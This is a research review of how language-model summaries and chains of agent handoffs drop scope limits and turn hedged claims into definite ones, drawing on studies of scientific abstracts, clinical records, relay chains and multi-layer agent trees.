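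Two other studies are relevant but measure different things. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 models sometimes made claims more certain when rewriting them, which is a change in certainty, not scope. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to judge how well small sets of papers supported 96 takeaways. The models became much more cautious once they could answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". The benchmark's answer key contained only "moderate" and "weak", so the scoring counted this caution as error. Still, a model that writes an overly broad summary may be able to judge the evidence more carefully when asked.

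### Can a general statement be a fair summary?

Grawitch's main objection applies whichever model writes the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee count any claim broader than the abstract's wording as an error, but abstracts are short and cautious, and people often read a summary to find out what a result means. Researchers themselves go well beyond the abstract in their discussion sections. On this view, much of the measured overgeneralization reflects the difference in genre between abstracts and summaries.

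This is partly right. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that some generics are justified and useful, and they did not try to separate these from the rest. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred the model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, though replacing technical terms made some passages less precise.

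The claim about discussion sections is less certain. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of eight journals the discussion was the most cautious section, and in the humanities and social science journals the sections were similar. Thelwall measured the strength of claims but not their scope, and used one model and one publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, a subagent that can read only abstracts starts from a firmer version of the finding than the discussion section gives.

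Whether a generic is a fair summary also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also ran 50 chats each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce..."), a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how credible the finding was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people.

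Across all groups, participants judged generics to be broader than past-tense versions by 0.36 points and broader than hedged versions by 0.30, so the wording does affect what readers take away. They also found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics.

Readers differed a lot, however, in how broadly they interpreted the generics. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower, so experts seem to supply some of the caution missing from a sentence like "statins reduce cardiovascular events." ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the generics broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 also rated them more credible than laypeople did, by more than a full point.

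One result supports Grawitch. Laypeople read past-tense claims almost as broadly as generic ones, so a summary that changes only the tense may do them little harm. The two models lowered their ratings for the past tense even less than laypeople did, if at all.

The study is limited because it presented the conclusions without any context, and a high rating may mean only that the reader noticed how broad the sentence was. Some of the models' high ratings may also be justified, because a model may know of other studies that support the finding, a reason DeepSeek often gave.

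### When the reader is an orchestrator

Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment resembles one step of delegation, in which a subagent reads a paper and reports on it. But a real subagent usually has a specific question to answer and several sources to read. Its instructions could lead it to keep or drop different limits than a general summary would.

The objection about the purpose of summaries is weaker when the reader is an orchestrator. A person who wants the gist of a study can often do without the details, but an orchestrator has to use the finding, and it may not be clear in advance which limit will matter. Suppose the orchestrator has to advise on whether a teenager should take dulaglutide for two years. The original abstract would show that the trial lasted 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary would fit a trial of any length, so it gives the orchestrator no particular reason to check, even if the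 report links to the paper. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), which tests a pipeline of several model stages, treats missing evidence separately from conflicting evidence because a gap may not give later stages a clear signal that something is wrong.

An orchestrator is also unlikely to discount the claim as an expert would. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome but were worded to make the treatment look good. Each abstract also had a neutral version. On a scale from 0 to 10, the favorable wording raised human experts' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more, even those of models that were good at recognizing such wording when asked about it.

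The models also passed the effect on in their plain-language summaries. Three judge models rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the summary came from the favorably worded abstract. The models tested were older, and the most recent ones may resist better. But in the example that Yun and colleagues print, the favorably worded abstract still includes the non-significant result for the main outcome, so a model could have discounted the wording by looking at the numbers. An orchestrator often can't do that, because it receives only a claim such as "the treatment is effective".

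## Do summaries keep words such as "may" and "possible"?

A summary can state a trial's patients, dose and 26-week length and still change "may be effective" to "is effective". This makes the claim sound more certain without making it broader. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens in a single rewriting step. *From 'May' to 'Is'*, by Belem, Wu and colleagues, compares how certain a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. *Possible or Definite?*, by Du, Lu and Qu, tracks thousands of individual diagnoses from medical records into summaries, which separates diagnoses that lost their hedge from those that were left out.

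### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues asked models to reword texts without changing their meaning. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the certainty difference between the original text, *x*ₒ, and the model's version, *x*ₘ, is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Suppose readers would put "Retries may cause the slowdown" at 0.4 and "Retries cause the slowdown" at 0.9. The difference is 0.5, and a positive difference means the rewrite sounds more certain. The certainty distortion rate, CD, is the share of rewrites in which the difference isn't zero. It splits into upward and downward shifts:

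$$\text{CD} = \text{CD}_{\uparrow} + \text{CD}_{\downarrow}$$

The distortion rate counts both increases and decreases in certainty, so a model that raises certainty in 30% of texts and lowers it in another 30% has a distortion rate of 60% but no overall bias.

The researchers could not measure *c* directly from a text, so they first tried classifiers that score one text at a time. The scores barely changed when the wording became stronger. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence beginning "These findings suggested the importance of" and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support" in place of "suggested".

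They therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The judge isn't told which text is the original. It writes down what makes each one sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It does this twice, the second time with the texts in reverse order. If both answers favor the same text by different amounts, the weaker answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

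To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of the same kind, 20 pairs each. Their agreement with one another was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge still matched the average opinion better than a typical participant did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one reader, but readers would disagree about many of the shifts it reports.

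In a second check, on pairs with a known answer, an earlier version of the judge caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. However, in 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it saw an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4. Some of these may be real differences, since three of the researchers also agreed poorly when they labeled such pairs by hand. If the judge raises false alarms at a similar rate in the main experiments, they could account for all of a measured distortion rate of 12% or 13%, but not all of a 75% rate.

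### Results for single sentences

The main experiments used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would, and they paraphrased or simplified the X-ray sentences. The first four columns of figures show the distortion rate in percent, and the last two show the number of upward shifts per downward shift.

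| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

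Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

According to one source sentence, peer influence and the culture of a specialty appear to be significant factors in how doctors prescribe antibiotics. Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. According to another, 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku wrote that the regimen "significantly reduced" it. In the news task, three of the models replaced "these studies provide evidence that" with a statement that scientists or researchers "have discovered" the result, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

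This imbalance could have come from the choice of sources, because a heavily hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose. Belem and colleagues checked this by ranking the sources by certainty and comparing the bottom quarter with the top quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already among the most confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" to say that the analysis "proves" it.

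Most of the shifts counted in the 75% figure are small. When the researchers counted only the pairs that the judge rated clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, so this tendency doesn't depend on slight differences that may not be real.

Distortion rates were also lower when measured with one of the older classifiers, at 29% to 42% in news rewriting and 6% to 13% in X-ray paraphrases. Llama was no longer an exception by this measure, since it raised certainty in 11.8% of X-ray paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. The classifier matched human opinion less well than GPT-5.4 mini did, so this doesn't prove that model's result for Llama wrong, but the exception is less secure than the general tendency.

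People also change the certainty of findings when they write about them. The judge marked a shift in 23.9% of the news sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, about half the lowest rate for any model in the news task. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had more context and weren't working from a single sentence. The University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2022) announced a large study in which journalists tended to temper scientific claims rather than exaggerate them.

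### Do larger models keep hedges better?

The five models in the table are mostly the small, cheap versions that a developer might pick for subagents. For three of the families, the researchers also tested larger or newer models on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. All figures are percentages of rewrites. Downward shifts are the total minus the upward shifts, and they follow quite a different pattern from the upward ones.

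| Model | News, up | News, down | X-ray, up | X-ray, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
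| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In the Claude family, the larger models inflated certainty less often in news writing but still deflated it about a quarter of the time. The two larger GPT models had a different problem. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it for news findings, but raised it almost six times as often as it lowered it for X-ray sentences. The figure of "1.5 to 2 times" is therefore an average across mostly small models and a poor guide to how a particular larger model will treat a particular kind of text. Newer models have replaced most of these, and the comparison partly mixes size with release date.

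None of the eight models preserved certainty reliably. GPT-5.4 mini did best, but it still failed on 39.5% of news paraphrases and 11.1% of X-ray paraphrases. Because it was the judge too, it might have favored its own writing, but the older classifier also ranked it best in its family.

### Whole abstracts and reports

A subagent rarely rewrites one sentence at a time, so Belem and colleagues had the first five models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in a single sentence, as if for a literature review. The models also paraphrased or simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched the claims in the original and the rewrite, then compared how certainly the two texts stated each claim.

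In the abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims shifted, and upward shifts were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as downward ones. In the X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences shifted, and the ratio of upward to downward shifts ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose, such as "The right lung is clear", so the low rate isn't evidence that hedges survive better in longer texts.

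The study's most striking number is the ratio of 11.3 for Claude Haiku, but the evidence behind it is weak. The researchers checked the X-ray version of this judge on 160 constructed pairs, which they also used to improve its instructions, and no outside annotators took part. They had no similar test set for the abstracts.

The method also ignores any claim that the rewrite omits, because certainty can be compared only when a claim appears in both texts. The abstracts averaged 246 words, so a one-sentence summary has to leave out most of what they contain.

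### Losing a claim and losing its hedge

If a summary of a patient's record leaves out "possible pneumonia", the next doctor may never look for pneumonia, and if it shortens the phrase to "pneumonia", the doctor may start treating it. An orchestrator faces the same two risks, which need different checks. It can notice a missing topic by comparing the report with its own brief, but it can't tell from a confident sentence that the word "possible" was removed.

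If a measure looks only at the claims that survive in a summary, a model could also get a perfect score simply by deleting every uncertain claim, because no hedges would be left to distort.

Du and colleagues avoid this by reporting survival separately. They collected 1,200 documents, which were either sections of hospital discharge summaries and radiology reports or whole pathology reports. A program found 9,184 items in them, each pairing a target, such as "pneumonia", with a cue that shows how the writer regards it, such as "possible". Each cue belongs to one of five levels.

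| Level | What the writer conveys | Typical cues | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient doesn't have it | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probable | More likely present than absent | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | One reasonable possibility | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | The information doesn't settle it | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
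| Non-asserted | Something to check for | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three models then wrote two versions of each document, a handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. If *S* is the set of all source items and *S*₊ the set whose target appears in the output, the first rate is

$$\text{Target retained} = \frac{|S_+|}{|S|}$$

The other rates use *S*₊ as the denominator. The uncertainty retained rate is the share of surviving items that stay at the same level, and the certainty assertion rate is the share that lose their cue, so the target reads as a definite statement.

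Handoff summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 55.25% of source items. Of the items kept, 43.32% had the same level of certainty as in the source, and 41.90% had become definite. So of every 100 source items, about 55 survive, including 24 with their certainty unchanged (0.5525 × 0.4332) and 23 that now read as definite (0.5525 × 0.4190). The summaries omit the other 45.

That leaves about 8 survivors. Roughly 3 moved part of the way toward certainty and 1 became more hedged. The other 4 don't fall into any of the published categories, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to them. The same calculation for all three models, with instructions that didn't mention uncertainty, gives these results per 100 source items:

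| Model and task | Gone | Level kept | Now definite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff | 45 | 24 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff | 50 | 23 | 19 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handoff | 47 | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 67 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 53 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 52 | 18 | 21 | 9 |

Omission is the most common outcome in every row. Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, and some of the omissions in the patient versions may not be real. The program searches for the target by its wording or its code in a medical dictionary, so it could miss a "pleural effusion" that the model had reworded as "fluid around the lungs".

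Among the items that survived, the models made hedged statements definite far more often than they added doubt, which they did to only 1% or 2% of the items. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports the same general direction, although the two studies used different texts, tasks and instruments.

Of the tasks in the two studies, the handoff summary is also the most similar to delegation, because its reader has to continue the work. The main difference is that a subagent summarizes its own investigation, while these models summarized someone else's finished notes.

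### What the statements of absence do to the rates

About 35% of the source items state a definite absence, such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), so they contain no doubt for a summary to lose. An item counts as having kept its level if the model copies the phrase. Deleting only the word "no" would give the patient a collapsed lung in the summary, which is a much cruder mistake than dropping a hedge and presumably a rarer one.

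The absences therefore probably make the models look better than they are at keeping real hedges. Du and colleagues don't give results for each level, so the effect can only be estimated roughly. If absences survive Claude Haiku's handoff summary as often as other items and always keep their level, they would account for about 19 of the 55 surviving items and 19 of the 24 whose level stayed intact. Of the other 36 survivors, which did express some doubt, only 4 or 5 would have kept their level, and 23, or nearly two thirds, would have become definite.

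If the summary instead drops every absence, all 55 remaining items are uncertain, and the published 43% and 42% apply to them directly. The truth is probably between these two cases.

An error in the opposite direction is also possible. The paper gives "ruled out" as an example of a cue for absence, but its full list of cues for that level doesn't contain the phrase. If the program used the full list, it might have found no cue in "pneumothorax was ruled out" and counted the pneumothorax as a definite assertion. Separate rates for the five levels would largely settle this.

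A summary can also create uncertainty by omitting a negative finding such as "no pneumothorax". *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) notes that when a radiologist's report doesn't mention a finding, it is often unclear whether the finding was absent or the writer was being brief, and the reader of such a summary faces the same question.

The levels also overlap. The full list puts "possible" and "could be" under both the possible and the non-asserted level, so whether an item is counted as keeping its level can depend on how the program resolved the overlap. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted items and found 82% of them correct on average.

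### Reworded hedges and counts of hedge words

Programs that search for particular words have trouble recognizing a hedge that has been reworded. In a pilot test for *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a study of how agents compress notes for storage in memory, the model often changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation". The scoring program counted the hedge as lost, even though the new wording still expressed doubt.

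Replacing the word counter with a judge model caused a different error. When a stored note contained two signs of doubt, the judge tended to list both in a format the software couldn't read, so the software scored the note as having none. The bug affected 6% of the trials at that point, the ones in which doubt had survived most clearly.

With the bug fixed, Kwon found a three-way split much like the one in the medical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to summarize eight notes in a total of 25 words. When a claim's hedge was in parentheses, the summary kept the claim and its hedge 21% of the time, stated the claim as fact 28% of the time, and left the claim out 52% of the time. A 25-word limit is much tighter than that of a normal subagent report, so the exact percentages don't apply to those reports.

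Counts of hedge words can also suggest that summaries become more cautious. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from around 5% of words to 0.9%. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases", became more frequent. Words expressing certainty became rarer, as did tentative words in general.

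The higher rate of formal hedges in the summaries is evidence against the idea that summarizing always makes a text more assertive. Some of these hedges may be translations of conversational ones, in which case the summaries kept the doubt but worded it more formally. Many of the missing words may have been habits of speech that never qualified a claim. But the study compared rates per word and didn't match individual claims, so a summary could have a higher rate of formal hedges because it had removed the conversational filler around them. Wake and colleagues interpret the result mainly as a loss of spoken uncertainty.

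They also tested how the change affected a reader, in this case a second model that judged whether each video was misleading. The model mistook 1 of the 64 misleading videos for sound when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. Part of this is a general shift toward trust, since the model also wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos with the transcripts but only 2 with the summaries. Still, the summaries made dubious videos more convincing without using more words that express certainty, possibly because they used more institutional and technical terms and fewer emotional ones.

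*SciZoom* (2026) made a larger count, comparing machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became common writing aids. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. Models may have removed hedges while polishing drafts, but the two sets of abstracts describe different research, and authors may have changed their own habits.

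*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at how clinicians edit AI-drafted visit notes in everyday practice. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, and the text they inserted elsewhere contained another 77,981. They evidently wanted more qualifications than the drafts gave them. The counts don't show how many of the added hedges had been spoken during the visit and dropped by the software, and how many came from the clinicians' own judgment afterward.

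## Does the loss grow with each layer of reports?

Most of the rates so far are for a single rewrite, but a subagent, an intermediate agent and the orchestrator may each rewrite a finding in turn.

Suppose a step keeps a given hedge 80% of the time. If every later step is equally likely to drop it, the share of hedges that survive *k* steps is

$$0.8^k$$

or 64% after two steps and 51% after three. If nearly all the loss happens when an agent first writes the finding down, and later agents mostly copy what they receive, the share stays near 80% however many layers there are. Fewer layers would help in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Experiments have found both patterns. Which one appears seems to depend on what the instructions ask each agent to do with the text, and on how much doubt the text still contains.

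### A chain of 100 agents

A relay chain works like the game of telephone. Each language model receives a text and an instruction and writes a new text, and the next model receives only that new text and the same instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps, each a fresh call to Gemini 3.0 Flash. In the prompt, they told the model that the information came from an AI agent, asked it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", and ended with "Just write your message."

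In their notation, the text at step *t* + 1 is a random draw that depends only on the text at step *t* and the fixed instruction, *C*:

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathbb{T}(s_t \mid C)$$

If a detail is missing from one text, later models can therefore only guess at it.

In Study 1, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with an invented 195-word news article about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. They tracked 26 elements of the article, including names, dates, figures, quotations and two hedges, through 100 runs of the chain. On average, 8.8 elements (34%) survived all 100 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving elements settled at around nine. By the end, the texts were about 50 words long.

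The name of the city survived in every run. A single handoff removed about half of the hedges. Quotations, percentages and durations lasted one to three steps. A final instruction to share the information with a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost.

The result for hedges is weaker than it sounds because it rests on two phrases and one model. One phrase is a councilman's argument that the budget was "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities, is hardly a hedge. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the budget warning may reach the end of the chain as an unqualified assertion. But as with the medical records, a missing hedge doesn't show that the claim was passed on without it. The models may have dropped the councilman's whole argument, since the claims in the article also had a half-life of one step.

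Some evidence suggests that the objection faded as a whole. Of the people who read a version from the end of a chain, 88% knew what share of residents supported the renovation, but only 1% could name the councilman who voted against it.

### Hedged texts become firmer and overconfident ones milder

For Study 2, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight, describing the link as "speculative" in the most cautious text and as "mathematical fact" in the most extreme. They sent each text through 100 chains and scored how assertive the wording was, from 0 for heavily hedged to 10 for absolute certainty.

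The texts' average scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The four most hedged texts gained 0.51 to 1.78 points, while the five most assertive lost 1.29 to 2.60. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

Relaying doesn't always inflate confidence. In these chains, the direction of change depended on whether a text started above or below 4.4. Agents further up may tone down a subagent's overstated finding, but they are likely to make a tentative one firmer. After 100 steps, the originally assertive texts averaged 4.54 and the originally hedged ones 4.29, so an orchestrator could hardly tell from the wording which claims had started as guesses. That information is lost even if the average level of certainty stays the same.

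Some of this drift looks like good editing because the starting texts were unusual. The most cautious one hedges a claim that nobody doubts, saying that sweeteners "might be considered by some as potential substitutes for sugar". The most extreme one says that they have eliminated the need for sugar entirely. A carefully written report might change less.

Human readers also found both texts more credible after the chain than before it, and rated the texts' confidence as more appropriate. On a seven-point scale, the appropriateness rating rose from 3.72 to 4.74 for the hedged text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive text. However, the readers were judging tone, as they had no evidence to compare the texts with.

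Study 2 doesn't show what happens after two or three handoffs, because Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts only at every tenth step. For example, the first two steps would narrow the gap by only 4% if the change were spread over all 100 steps, but by 34% if it all happened in the first ten, assuming the gap narrowed by an equal proportion at each step.

Repeated revision can also add hedges. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) includes three runs in which a team of agents wrote a third draft. In all three, hedges were more frequent in the third draft than in the first, and in one they rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per 1,000 words. But these agents were revising a draft rather than passing on a finding, and three runs are too few to establish a trend.

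### Five paraphrases in a row

*From 'May' to 'Is'* measured certainty after every step, which makes it more useful for short chains. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, up to five times. The judge model compared every version with the original, so each figure is the total shift up to that step.

For scientific findings, most of the shifts in certainty happened in the first paraphrase, and then the shares of sentences that had become more certain or less certain both levelled off. For sentences from chest X-ray reports, the share that had become more certain kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, and the increase across the models was 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that had become less certain stayed flat.

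The growth in certainty is probably real. The judge's false alarms could become more common as the wording moves further from the original, but such errors should also raise the downward share, which didn't rise.

The loss does grow, but more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If each paraphrase strengthened 20% of the sentences that were still unchanged, and none of these changes were reversed, 67% of the sentences would be more certain after five paraphrases. The actual figure was 40%, so the first paraphrase accounted for as much of the increase as the next four combined.

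The X-ray sentences contained more doubt to begin with, which may explain the difference between the fields. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the X-ray sentences, against 1.54 in the scientific findings. They also give examples of wording that gradually becomes more certain. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" becomes "may be present" and then "are present". In another chain, an opacity that "could represent" early pneumonia becomes an infiltrate that the image suggests, and then one that it gives evidence of. No single step in that chain looks like a serious distortion, so a check that compares each version only with the one before it could pass all of them.

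The number of markers may not be the cause, because the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways. The scientific findings may also have changed somewhat after the first step. The judge's scores, which also reflect the size of a shift, moved further toward certainty between the first and fifth versions in both fields, so some claims may have kept getting firmer after the share of changed sentences levelled off.

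### Instructions to pass on everything

In the chains of 100 agents, the prompt asked for "the important parts", which encouraged every model to leave something out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told each model to reissue the complete message. The messages were invented work briefs with 12 facts each, such as who was responsible for a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. They passed through six models in one of five formats, from free prose to JSON, a structured data format.

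With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts could still be recovered from the message after six steps, whatever the format. Nearly all of the loss came when the first model converted the brief into the new format. Asking each model to analyze the brief before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed accuracy by less than two points. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, only 61% to 82% of the facts were left after six steps, and the losses continued after the first conversion.

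Zeng concludes that a chain of text messages loses a lot only if the models have to transform the content or are too weak to copy it. This fits the contrast with the 100-agent chains, although those chains also used a different model and different texts. An agent that summarizes reports has to transform them, so it is more like the chains in which agents were asked for the important parts.

The briefs contained no hedges, so the 97.3% isn't evidence that a strong model would preserve "may". Another part of the experiment suggests what happens after a hedge is lost. After the third step, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one and let the small model continue. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The later models had no way to detect the error. Similarly, if a subagent reports "retries cause the slowdown", a faithful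 agent above it will pass on the same claim.

### Summaries of summaries

A chain can lose information because a new agent takes over, because a note is too short, or because each note is based on an earlier note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, earns a score from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives, so the next player needs the rules rather than a list of winning moves.

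Each game's rules fit in a 300-character note. All six models averaged at least 4.6 points with such a note from the game's designer, and 2.2 or less with no note. Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol in lives 5 to 8, on the ten games where it lost most from handoffs.

| Method | What the player of each new life knows | Score |
|---|---|---|
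| Relay | A 300-character note, whose writer saw only the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note, whose writer saw the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Record relay | The full record of every earlier life | 4.29 |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

If *R*, *C*, *F* and *M* are the scores in the order of the table, the total loss from handing over by notes splits into three parts:

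$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first part of the loss comes from changing the agent, the second from compressing the record once, and the third from summarizing summaries. For GPT-6.1 Sol, these are −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82 points, which add up to 2.59. Writing each note from the full record avoids the third part, so it recovers 70% of the loss without making the note longer.

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
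|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Liu reports that repeated compression accounts for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra. This share is inflated because fresh agents with the full record did better than the agent that had played every life, which reduces the total loss. By the same arithmetic, a single compression accounts for another 55%, so repetition causes about 1.5 times as much loss as a single compression. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest of the three models, a single compression causes slightly more loss than repetition.

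The table also covers only the ten games with the largest loss for each model. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost an average of 0.64 points, and writing notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of those points, or 61%. All six models lost something in the relay. For four of them, a chain of eight agents did about as well as a single agent had after four lives.

The notes help explain the loss. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, the rule was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. When a rule was missing from a note, it appeared in the next one only 14% of the time. Liu concludes that chains are better at passing on a conclusion than at reaching one. A player can discover some rules only by comparing several lives, and a writer who has seen one life doesn't know which odd observations to keep.

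Different instructions made little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, lists updating the last summary as a way to avoid "a copy of a copy", but labels this as a belief, not a tested result. Updating the note helped very little in these games. A longer note helped much more, raising the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because it had room for observations as well as conclusions.

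These experiments measure rules that an agent has worked out, not hedges, though the two can be related. In the invented log file example, one of the three files showed no retries before the slowdown, and a subagent might leave that out as an oddity. If another subagent had found a database fault at the same time, the two observations together would be evidence against retries as the cause. An orchestrator that receives only "retries appear to cause the slowdown" can't make that connection.

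The chains were also deeper than most agent hierarchies. By lives 5 to 8, the players were relying on notes that had already been rewritten three to six times, each time from an earlier note. One or two rounds of rewriting would presumably do less harm.

### What two or three layers add

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings disappear with each extra layer. In this model, agents form a tree, and each one summarizes what it receives from below. If there are *N* findings and *k* layers of summarizing, the number that reach the top is

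$$Y = C^k N^{1-\delta}$$

where *C* is the chance that a single item survives a single summary and *δ* describes how much harder it is for an item to survive when there are many others. The number of layers affects only *C*. He estimates *C* from research agents' logs, using 550 searches that returned exactly one result. The agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time.

After a further deduction for subagents that misunderstand their task, two layers deliver 53.6% of what a single agent reading everything would deliver, and three layers deliver 28.7%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for reports, because an agent may ignore a search result that is useless, but an orchestrator asked for the report it receives. However, the model counts a finding as delivered even if it arrives without its hedge.

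He still finds that adding layers can help, because they protect the top agent from errors. With 100 findings, a single agent must read all 100, while the top agent in an evenly divided two-layer tree reads only 10 summaries. Balancing this benefit against the lost findings gives an optimum of two or three layers. But the benefit depends on the agents below catching errors or leaving them out, and a claim that has lost its hedge is hard to recognize as an error from the summary alone.

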